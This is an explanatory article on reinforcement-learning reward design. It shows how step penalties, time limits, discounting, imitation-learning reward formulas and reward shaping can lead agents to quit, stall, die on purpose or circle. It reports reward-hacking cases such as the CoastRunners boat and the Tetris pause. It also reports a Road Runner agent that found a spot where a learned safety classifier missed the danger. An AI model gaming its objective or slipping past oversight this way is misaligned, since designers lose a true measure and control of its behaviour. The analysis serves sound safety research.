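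Suppose a simulated wolf has 20 seconds to catch a sheep. It gains 10 points for a catch, loses 0.1 points every second, and loses 1 point if it runs into a boulder, which ends the run. Standing still for all 20 seconds scores −2, while running into a boulder at once scores −1. If any catch comes at the end of the 20 seconds, a wolf that catches the sheep with probability p averages 10p − 2 points, which is better than running into a boulder only if p is above 10%.

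A skilled wolf earns 8 points, so the reward function favours hunting. But a beginner that catches fewer than one sheep in ten does better by ramming a boulder immediately. Once it has learned to do that, it gets no more practice at hunting, so more training of the same kind may not help. By the usual test this is a failure to learn, since a much higher return is available.

### How large the penalty for failure should be

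Under the quitting rule, the obvious fix is to make K larger than cT. With a 3-point penalty, hitting the boulder is worse than standing still, so the wolf has no reason to end the run early.

The side effect of a larger boulder penalty is that the wolf may stop chasing sheep. Suppose a beginner that chases sheep catches one in 2% of runs, hits a boulder after an average of 10 seconds in 60%, and runs out of time in the rest. Under the original rule, its average return is −1.8, which is worse than ramming a boulder at once but better than standing still. With a boulder penalty of 3 points, its average return falls to −3.0, and standing still for 20 seconds becomes the best option.

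The other fix is to penalise the unused time. A wolf that hits a boulder after 5 seconds is also penalised for the remaining 15, so every failed run loses 2 points, however it ends.

| Rule | Ram at once | Stand still | Beginner's chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder costs 1 | −1 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Boulder costs 3 | −3 | −2 | −3.0 |
| Boulder costs only the unused time | −2 | −2 | −1.8 |

Under the last rule, any chance of a catch makes chasing better than either kind of failure. But the wolf's only reason to avoid boulders is now that hitting one ends its chance of catching a sheep. If the designers want to discourage collisions further, they have to add another penalty, and then the wolf becomes cautious again. This beginner would keep chasing only if the added penalty were less than a third of a point.

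Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, used a penalty of this kind in a practical task, training a program to tune designs, such as the position of an antenna, using a slow simulator. At each step the program could run the simulator or rely on a quicker approximation. It lost 1 point each time it ran the simulator, and a run ended after 50 simulator uses in most tasks, or after 1,000 steps. Under these penalties alone, the program could have earned the highest possible return, 0, by never using the simulator and never finding a good design.

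Bakker and colleagues therefore deducted the unused part of the budget from each failed run's return, plus 1 more point. A program that fails after 10 uses of the simulator loses 10 points for those, 40 for the unused ones and 1 more, for a return of −51. Every failed run scores −51, while the worst success scores −50. In the antenna task, their trained programs needed 7 or 8 uses on average to reach the target, compared with 23 for an earlier method, so they were evidently using the simulator less without giving up. One limitation is that a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt, so the return gives no guidance until the program first succeeds.

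In the grid, a larger penalty for the bad exit can also make a robot that has already learned the task too cautious. The best policy depends only on the step penalty divided by the difference between the two exits' rewards. Changing the bad exit from −1 to −3 doubles that difference from 2 to 4, which doubles every threshold. From the square beside the bad exit, the robot then heads for +1 at any step penalty up to 3.30, instead of 1.65. But the threshold below which it takes no risks also doubles, from 0.022 to 0.044, so at the usual step penalty of 0.04 the robot beside the bad exit now pushes against the wall. It takes 11 steps on average to reach the +1 exit, whereas heading there directly would take about 2 steps, with a 12% risk of falling into the bad exit. The detour is worthwhile if the designers consider the bad exit three times as bad as before, but it wastes time if they chose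 −3 only to stop the robot quitting.

### Time limits that make doing nothing cheap

A time limit also caps the penalty for failing. In the textbook's example, the robot is in the square below the one beside the −1 exit. With 100 steps left, it can take the safe way round, but with only three it has to go straight up past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1.

A shorter limit can also make it best not to try. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians to walk to a goal using as little energy as possible. In their basic model, a person moving at speed v (in metres per second) uses

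2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per second for each kilogram of body weight. The most efficient speed is about 1.33 metres per second, at which each metre costs 3.35 joules per kilogram. A pedestrian who reaches the goal leaves the simulation and uses no more energy.

Suppose the goal is 10 metres away. Walking there takes 7.5 seconds and incurs a total penalty of 33.5. Standing still for 12 seconds incurs a penalty of 26.8, so with a 12-second limit the best policy is not to move, even though there is plenty of time to reach the goal. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that the limit has to be more than twice the walking time before walking incurs the smaller penalty.

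Discounting can bring the problem back even when the time limit is long enough. With the 20-second limit used in the experiments, the total penalty for standing still is 44.6, which is more than the penalty for walking 10 metres. But each step lasts a tenth of a second, and with γ = 0.99 per step, the discounted penalties are 23.6 for walking and 19.3 for standing still. This happens because most of the energy penalty for walking comes early, while much of the penalty for not arriving comes late and is discounted heavily.

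Their pedestrians behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Those trained from scratch on energy use, without any extra reward for progress towards the goal, ended up standing still. This could have been a failure to learn, because a beginner that moves around without finding the goal is penalised for the movement as well as the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore switched pedestrians that could already reach their goals to the energy reward. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty for failing to arrive, they soon stopped walking, but with γ = 1 they kept walking and performed as well as those trained with the best version of the reward. This is good evidence that discounting made standing still the more rewarding policy, at least in the one crowd scenario where they ran the comparison.

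The obvious fix is to penalise an agent that hasn't arrived by the time limit. Kwiatkowski and colleagues first set this penalty to the energy a pedestrian would need to walk the remaining distance at the most efficient speed. Some pedestrians exploited this by approaching the goal slowly and taking the penalty instead of walking the rest of the way. The penalty was based on an efficient walk in a straight line, which takes less energy than getting through a crowd. Discounting also reduced the penalty because it came at the end. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its full value at the start.

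A second version estimated the remaining penalty from the pedestrian's own average speed, so moving slowly increased the final penalty. This worked better, but a pedestrian that had hardly moved received an enormous penalty, which disrupted training, and one that had moved away from the goal would have received a bonus. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had to set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second for the estimate.

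Another of their repairs rewards pedestrians for each metre of progress towards the goal. This is an example of *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide learning beyond those that measure the desired result. A reward of 3.35 per metre exactly cancels the energy penalty for walking straight to the goal at the most efficient speed, so each second of that walk has a total reward of zero. Any other speed has a negative total reward, including standing still, which has a reward of −2.23 per second. Pedestrians therefore gain nothing by delaying or avoiding the walk, and the most efficient speed remains the best one whatever the discount factor.

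## Imitation learners that quit early or never finish

Some programs learn their reward function from examples of expert behaviour, so nobody has to choose a step cost. They can still quit at once or wander until the time limit, because the usual formulas for turning examples into rewards can make every reward negative or every reward positive. The effect is much like adding a constant to each step's reward.

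### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant, k, to the reward for every step. Without discounting, this changes the return of a run of T steps by kT. If all runs have the same length, their ranking stays the same. If the lengths differ, a positive k favours long runs and a negative k favours short ones. With discounting, the change is k(1 − γ^T) ÷ (1 − γ), as with the step penalties in the grid world.

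For example, a robot earns 10 points for putting a glass on a shelf, which takes 10 steps, and nothing for anything else. It can also carry the glass around until the 50-step time limit, or drop it after 2 steps, which ends the run.

| Run | Original rewards | 1 point added per step | 2 points subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass on the shelf, 10 steps | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Glass carried around, 50 steps | 0 | 50 | −100 |
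| Glass dropped, 2 steps | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Carrying the glass around lasts 40 steps longer than shelving it and earns 10 points less, so it has the higher return when the constant k added to each step's reward exceeds 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.31. Subtracting 2 points per step produces the severe form of preference reversal, in which breaking the glass has the highest return.

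These reversals happen because the agent stops receiving the constant k when the run ends. If each run continued forever in a final state that also gave k at every step, every return would change by k ÷ (1 − γ), whatever the run's length, and the ranking would stay the same. Programmers usually give that final state a reward of zero, often without deciding to.

### An ideal agent that treats death as zero

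Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this result for a family of ideal agents based on AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence that no computer could run exactly. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its model of the world gives a probability to each observation and reward pair it might receive next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops acting and receives nothing more. They show that an agent maximising its return then behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 for ever.

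The two main theorems about seeking or avoiding death concern AIμ, an agent that already knows the true probabilities. If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0, because there are no later rewards to add up. When no reward is negative, no action can be worth less than 0. In their proof, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, and that action must therefore be worth more than death. When all rewards are negative, any action that leaves some chance of survival is worth less than 0, so death is the best choice.

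When rewards range from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome because it counts as a reward of 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward the agent receives while alive makes death the best outcome, tied only with a life in which every reward is 0 after the subtraction. In ordinary reinforcement learning without death, the same subtraction would not change the agent's preferences.

The theorems assume a known world, certain death and rewards of one sign. They don't apply unchanged to AIXI, which has to estimate its chance of dying and can never observe its own death. Each risk it survives makes a safe world seem more likely, so its estimated risk on the path it takes tends to zero, even if the true risk is high. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Martin and colleagues also warn that agents people can build may behave differently.

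Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since argued, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the missing probability can be interpreted as ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as death. Under that interpretation, a designer could give the unknown future a value other than zero. This affects how to interpret AIXI, but not programs whose episodes really do end with no further reward.

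### Rewards from a classifier

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations. The agent acts, and a second program, the classifier, learns to tell the agent's steps from the expert's. For each step, the classifier estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert. A formula turns D into a reward, and the agent learns to earn more of it. The classifier then learns from the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016.

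Three formulas are common. All of them give more reward to steps that look more like the expert's.

| Formula (natural logarithms) | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), never negative | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, never positive | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Both formulas rank steps in the same order, but they differ in whether taking another step is better than ending the episode. The first never penalises a step, even one that looks nothing like the expert's, so the agent has a reason to keep going (survival bias). The second gives even a nearly perfect step a small penalty, which gives the agent a reason to stop (termination bias). Programs that nominally use the same method can have different biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reports two implementations of GAIL that prolonged episodes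 and one that cut them short.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a world of three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent returns once from the second state to the first before it reaches the goal.

The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so a perfect classifier gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstration, so its D is 0. The never-negative formula gives these moves rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The detour has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.73.

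The classifier is unlikely to correct this as it continues to learn. If the agent circled for ever, the move to the goal would appear only in the demonstrations, and its D would rise towards 1, raising its reward. But circling for ever from the second state is worth about 34.5 points, and the move to the goal would earn that much only if the classifier's estimate of the chance that the agent had made it fell to about one in 10¹⁵. In practice, programmers cap the reward well below 34.5 points to keep training stable.

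Survival bias can also make a program appear to have learned from the expert when it has not. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so every step gave a reward of 0.69 and the demonstrations had no influence. Because staying upright is much of the task, the agent still scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

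### A learned reward for the end of the episode

The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that it still has a termination bias early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so most of its rewards are negative. If its steps typically get D = 0.1, it loses 2.2 points at each one and does best by ending the episode quickly, much like the lost robot in the grid world.

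Their correction is to stop treating the end as worth zero. They add a final state that repeats for ever and mark it with an extra number in the agent's observations. The classifier scores this state like any other, so its reward depends on how often the expert and the agent reach it. If that reward is r_end, the last real step of an episode also receives

γ × r_end ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this total is 99 times r_end. Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was less stable when they inserted the total directly, so they let the agent learn the value of the final state from examples of that state.

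They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the never-negative formula and no correction, the agent completely failed to imitate them, but with the correction it learned quickly. Their published algorithm also uses the formula that allows either sign, which may account for part of the improvement.

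### Tasks that can also end in failure

In the block tasks, the agent ended the episode by succeeding. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied tasks where failure also ends the episode, for example when a robot breaks the glass it was meant to pick up. They used five small grid worlds and 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each from a trained program.

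In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal, and in DoorKey it first has to find a key and unlock a door. In the other three tasks, the episode can also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the agent has to cross a room without touching lava. The table gives the proportion of test runs that succeeded.

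| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the never-negative formula, episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. Jena and colleagues explain this with an idealised classifier that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one and receive a discounted total of γR ÷ (1 − γ²). Alternating is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, regardless of the length of the route to the goal, and about 50 times as much when γ = 0.99.

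The never-positive formula worked perfectly when only success could end the episode early. In GoToDoor, its episodes were shorter on average than those with the either-sign formula, but fewer of them succeeded, as expected from termination bias. A version with D fixed at 0.5 shows the bias without any imitation. It succeeded in every run of Empty, where the quickest way to stop is to reach the goal. Jena and colleagues say that in GoToDoor it heads for the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time, although their results table lists a 38% success rate.

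The learned reward for the final state did worst in GoToDoor, probably because that state looks the same in Kostrikov and colleagues' design whether the agent has succeeded or failed. If the classifier gives the final state D = 0.6, the agent earns 0.41 × 99, or about 40 points, after any door under the either-sign formula. A wrong last step with D = 0.1 loses the agent only 2.2 points, so opening the nearest door is still a good choice. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original may perform better than these results indicate.

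Their preferred remedy, the either-sign formula, did best, but in the last three worlds it beat the never-positive formula by roughly two to seven test runs out of 60, based on only three training runs. Both formulas beat the never-negative one by much more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Jena and colleagues also argue that the either-sign formula removes both biases in principle. If a wrong action is penalised by R and a right one is rewarded by R, alternating between them has a negative total, so finishing is better. This holds if each wrong action undoes only one right one. If a single wrong action sent the agent three steps back along the expert's route, the agent would lose R and then gain 3R on the way forward, so circling would have a positive total. The argument also assumes a classifier that already recognises expert actions perfectly, so it doesn't resolve the problem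 Kostrikov and colleagues raise about the start of training.

### Choosing the sign to suit the task

Designers can choose the sign of the rewards to suit each task instead of looking for one formula that suits them all. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated aircraft in *Reward Learning with Trees*, using a reward function learned from comparisons between pairs of flights. Comparisons show which flight is better but not where zero lies, so the designer can make all the rewards positive or all negative. Bewley and colleagues wanted to avoid "perverse incentives for agents to terminate or elongate episodes". They used negative rewards for landing, where the end of an episode generally means success. In two tasks with a fixed length of 20 steps, the sign did not affect the incentive, so they chose positive rewards, which they found easier to interpret.

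In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots, on six simulated tasks such as threading and making coffee. Their reward compares how likely an action is under a program that copies expert demonstrations with how likely it would be if chosen at random. Because this reward is positive for expert actions, an agent could earn more by never finishing the task. They therefore subtracted the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward and capped the result so that it was always negative.

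The success rate rose from 14% to 92% in threading, but only from 22% to 27% in assembling nuts. These gains don't measure the effect of the reward's sign. A comparison program that received −1 at every step, and so had the same incentive to finish, never succeeded at threading in its typical test. Negative rewards suit this task because success ends the episode. If dropping something also ended the episode, they could encourage the robot to drop things, as in the example of the glass.

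Other recent methods keep the classifier. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots with an imitation reward between 0 and 1. Survival bias probably does little harm in this case, because the robots are supposed to stay on their feet and the method separately rewards them for moving at the commanded speed. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot-control models from a teacher's recorded runs, uses the logit of D, the formula whose reward can be positive or negative.

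*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to invent new reward formulas, and the examples it is given include the never-negative and never-positive ones. The instructions call for stable training and a high final score. Such a search could favour a formula simply because its sign suits the test tasks, since a constant positive reward did fairly well on Hopper without any demonstrations.

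## Game-playing programs that die on purpose, stall or circle

A program that learns to play a video game usually takes its reward function from the game's score. The game's makers designed that score for people, who also have their own idea of what it means to win. In three well-known cases, programs did well on their given objectives by losing a life, pausing the game forever, or ignoring the finish line.

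### Road Runner: dying to replay an easy level

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that flees a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that other researchers had already seen. The program lets itself be killed at a precise moment in Level 1. It then repeats part of that level, where it earns more than it would on Level 2, because Level 2 takes a long time to master.

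Suppose the program is near the end of Level 1 with one spare life. If it goes on to Level 2, it earns 200 points from each of its two lives, for a total of 400. If it dies first, it earns 1,000 points from replaying Level 1 and then 200 on Level 2 with its last life, for a total of 1,200. A player who can earn 2,000 points per life on Level 2 gets 4,000 by going on and only 3,000 by dying first. Dying first therefore scores higher for any player who would earn less than 1,000 points per life on Level 2.

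By the usual test this is a failure to learn. Discounting probably makes it harder to escape. The program's discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a point 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. A spare life is mostly useful later in the game, so the program loses little by giving one up now.

Researchers don't normally mind how often a game character dies in training. Saunders and colleagues declared every death on Level 1 a catastrophe so that they could test ways of preventing it. One method was a penalty for dying that exceeded the best return of their unsupervised programs by 15,000, so that no sequence of deaths and replays could be worthwhile.

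The penalised program died far less often than the unsupervised one, which lost more than ten thousand lives. But its death rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. At unpredictable times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly and incurred huge penalties. The penalty had removed the incentive to die, so something had gone wrong with the learning.

Saunders and colleagues used Pong to look for the cause. They had forbidden the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen, but a trained program still tried to enter the forbidden zone about 12 times in 1,000 episodes. The figure fell to 3 when they switched off learning, and to 0 when the program also took its most probable action every time. They concluded that the program forgets how bad the zone is once it avoids the zone and stops receiving the penalty, so it has to enter again from time to time to relearn this. The same may be true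 of Road Runner, but they tested this only in Pong.

A large penalty may also have no more effect than a small one. In one Space Invaders experiment, the learning method converted every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty of a million would have counted as a penalty of 1.

Saunders and colleagues had more success with blocking fatal moves. A person watched the program for four and a half hours and overrode such moves, and a classifier trained on those decisions then took over. An early version of the classifier worked until the program had played about 16 million frames. By then the program had learned to wait for the coyote in the top right-hand corner of the screen, where the classifier failed to recognise the danger. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training examples, the death rate fell from 2 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 for an unsupervised program. Blocking doesn't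 change the reward the game gives for a death, so training still rewards any death that the classifier misses.

### Tetris: pausing before the last piece

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program that paused Tetris. Murphy recorded himself briefly playing several Nintendo games. One program searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to rise as he played, such as the score or level number, and treated increases in them as progress. A second program then played the game by trying about 40 short sequences of button presses at each point, comparing where they might lead, and keeping the best. It did not use reinforcement learning. Murphy published the work at a humorous conference on 1 April, but the programs are real.

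One program played Tetris badly. It stacked the pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line, probably because placing a piece earns a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

A competent player scores far more than this by clearing lines, so the objective does not favour pausing over good play. But with the screen almost full, the program could find nothing better than pausing, because placing another piece would end the game, while pausing kept the values it had already reached. Some values may have kept rising. When the same program paused another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy thought the pause probably looked like modest progress because the memory location that tracks the music was still advancing.

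Pausing helped the program in Bubble Bobble. It paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until its search found a promising sequence, then resumed and killed three monsters. Removing the pause button would have prevented some good play as well as the stalling in Tetris. The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the button to get through the menus in his recordings. He was reluctant to ban it and suggested letting the program do nothing for a turn instead.

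Another fix would be to penalise every frame, so that waiting lowers the score. But a program that can't clear lines might then do best to lose immediately, by the quitting rule from the grid world.

### CoastRunners: circling instead of finishing

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. The program drove in a circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

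OpenAI also reports that no boat could score as much by completing the CoastRunners course in the normal way. Because the reward function itself rewards circling more than finishing, more training would only have made the boat better at circling. In Road Runner and Tetris, by contrast, good play would have earned more.

A bonus for finishing would only partly fix the problem. If the bonus were too small, the boat would stay in the lagoon. If it were large enough and the race had a time limit, the boat could still circle until it had just enough time left to reach the finish.

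All three results date from 2013 to 2017, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with game-playing programs from 2025 or 2026, so they are weak evidence about how current agents play. A stronger learner would probably master Level 2 of Road Runner and clear lines in Tetris, which would remove the reason to die or pause. But in CoastRunners it would probably find the lagoon sooner.

### Time limits in the task and in training

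How a program should act near the end of an episode depends on why the episode ends. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. A limit is part of the task if nothing after it matters, as in a timed race. Other limits exist only for training. For example, programmers may stop a walking robot every 300 steps and return it to the start so that it meets more varied situations, although they want it to walk indefinitely.

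When a time limit is part of the task, the best policy can change as time runs out. In one example, an agent starts in a safe state and can jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, and every later step in the trap loses 1. With three steps left, jumping has a return of 1 − 2 = −1. On the last step its return is 1, because the episode ends before any penalty. The best policy is therefore to wait and jump on the last step, which a program can learn only if it can tell how much time is left.

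In another example, a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, it has a 50% chance of moving up one place if it stays in the queue. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80% chance of moving up one place and a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. It earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, two simple policies give it these chances of arriving:

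| Steps left | Never overtakes | Always overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 12 | 7% | 34% |
| 18 | 59% | 35% |
| No limit | 100% | 35% |

The best policy switches between the two actions. One place from the exit with one step left, the car should overtake, because that gives it an 80% chance of reaching the exit instead of 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved, which gives it a 90% chance. Overtaking immediately, and again if necessary, gives it 88%. When Pardo and colleagues gave a program the remaining time as an input, it learned to adjust its risks to the time left. Programs without that input learned poorer policies that depended only on the car's position.

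Taking a risk late is therefore not always a sign of a perverse incentive. But this reward function gives 0 for both a collision and a late arrival, so a car with little time left loses no reward by risking a collision. If the designers consider a collision worse than a late arrival, they need to penalise it separately.

A time limit that exists only for training can produce the same recklessness, even when it has no use in the real task. Hopper, the one-legged robot from the imitation experiments, trained with a limit of 300 steps and received the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This helps in a timed race, but the robot would then fall. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it could stay upright for ever, its future rewards would be worth 100 points. Treating the time limit as the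 end of the task makes any rewards after it worth 0, so the robot loses nothing by falling at the end.

With γ = 1, a Hopper without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling. Across 19 simulated control tasks, programs with a clock generally learned better and more reliably than those without one, especially at γ = 1.

For time limits used only in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding to the return the program's estimate of its future rewards from the state where the episode was cut off. If the cut-off comes after N steps, in state s_N, this adds γ^N × V(s_N), where V is the estimated value of a state. A real ending, such as a fall, still adds nothing. A Hopper trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

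Another test used a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move loses 1 point and each episode lasts three steps. Without discounting, a program next to the 20-point goal and six moves from the other could earn 19 points immediately or 44 by going further, but three steps are not enough to reach the further goal. A program that treated the limit as part of the task and had a clock went to the nearest goal if it could arrive in time, and otherwise stayed still. A program without a clock headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time. With the estimate added at the cut-off, the program learned to go for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy if the limit is only for training.

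This repair depends on good estimates, and the program's estimate may be wrong if it has little data on what happens after the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest starting episodes from many different states.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets along the CoastRunners course as badly designed reward shaping, though they probably seemed a reasonable way to encourage progress. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had met the same problem in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

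Klassen's slides use a bicycle on a short row of positions to show the problem. Each move loses 1 point, except the last move into the goal, which earns 100. A shaping reward adds 3 points for each earlier move towards the goal. Moving forward then earns 2 points and moving back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes one step forward and one step back.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999, called *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then receives the extra reward

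F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Without discounting, a move forward gains 3 points of potential and a move back loses 3. The table shows the total return from the first position to the goal.

| Route | No shaping | 3 points per forward move | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
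| 10 detours first | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 detours first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The middle scheme rewards detours without limit. The potential-based scheme adds 9 points to every route, so the routes rank in the same order as they do without shaping.

The extra rewards cancel around any loop because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a loop through states A, B and C, without discounting, the sum is

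(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

With discounting, a single loop may not add up to exactly zero, but the terms still cancel over the whole run. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the original return of a run of N steps is G, the shaped return is

G + γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. The agent can't change where it starts, so Φ(s₀) has no effect on its choices. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, provided the potentials are bounded. The best policy is then the same with and without the shaping, no matter how the world responds to the agent's actions.

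### Where the episode stops

If the episode does end and the agent can choose its last state, the remaining term can change the best policy. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, a start state with zero potential and both endings one move away, the shaped returns are 109.9 and 990. The agent therefore chooses the ending with no reward, as it would at any discount factor above about 0.10.

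The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no later move can subtract what the last one added. With zero potential at both endings, the returns in Grześ's example are 100 and 0 again.

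The same condition applies when a time limit stops the episode. Otherwise, an agent that cannot reach the goal can do best by running out of time in a place with high potential. Setting the potential to zero at the limit removes this incentive, but also some of the guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal has a reward, every run that misses it then has the same return, however close it came. The paper therefore considers giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

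If the limit exists only for training, the fix that Pardo and colleagues recommend can avoid this trade-off. Potential-based shaping lowers the true value of every state by its potential, so the value of the last state becomes V(s_N) − Φ(s_N). Adding γ^N times this value to the shaped return cancels the leftover γ^N × Φ(s_N). The designer can then leave the potential unchanged, as long as the program estimates state values accurately.

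*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics had used simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee. Those rewards can work well if the agent never finds a profitable loop or if the other rewards outweigh the loop's reward. More recent methods often adjust the extra rewards during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods and finds that researchers have not settled how the speed of adjustment affects the stability of learning.

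Adding a correct potential to the game's score would not have fixed CoastRunners, because the potential is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the original rewards, and that policy was to circle in the lagoon. The designers would have had to replace the points for targets with a reward for finishing and use progress along the course as the potential, so that a lap of the lagoon earned the boat nothing.

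## Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train programs that drive cars, which, unlike the CoastRunners boat, can hurt people. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Under most of the reward functions for which they could calculate returns, a car that crashes halfway to its destination earns a higher return than one that never leaves its parking space.

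The audit covers research papers, most of which used simulated cars, so it is not evidence about the software in cars on public roads. Thirteen of the papers came from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from respected venues for driving research. Knox and colleagues arbitrarily picked ten of the papers for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they had to write to the researchers.

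### A crash compared with a parked car

People can often say which of two drives is better, even though they find it hard to say how many points a drive deserves. Knox and colleagues therefore compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays safely parked. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. A collision appeared impossible in one of the ten papers, which left nine reward functions to score.

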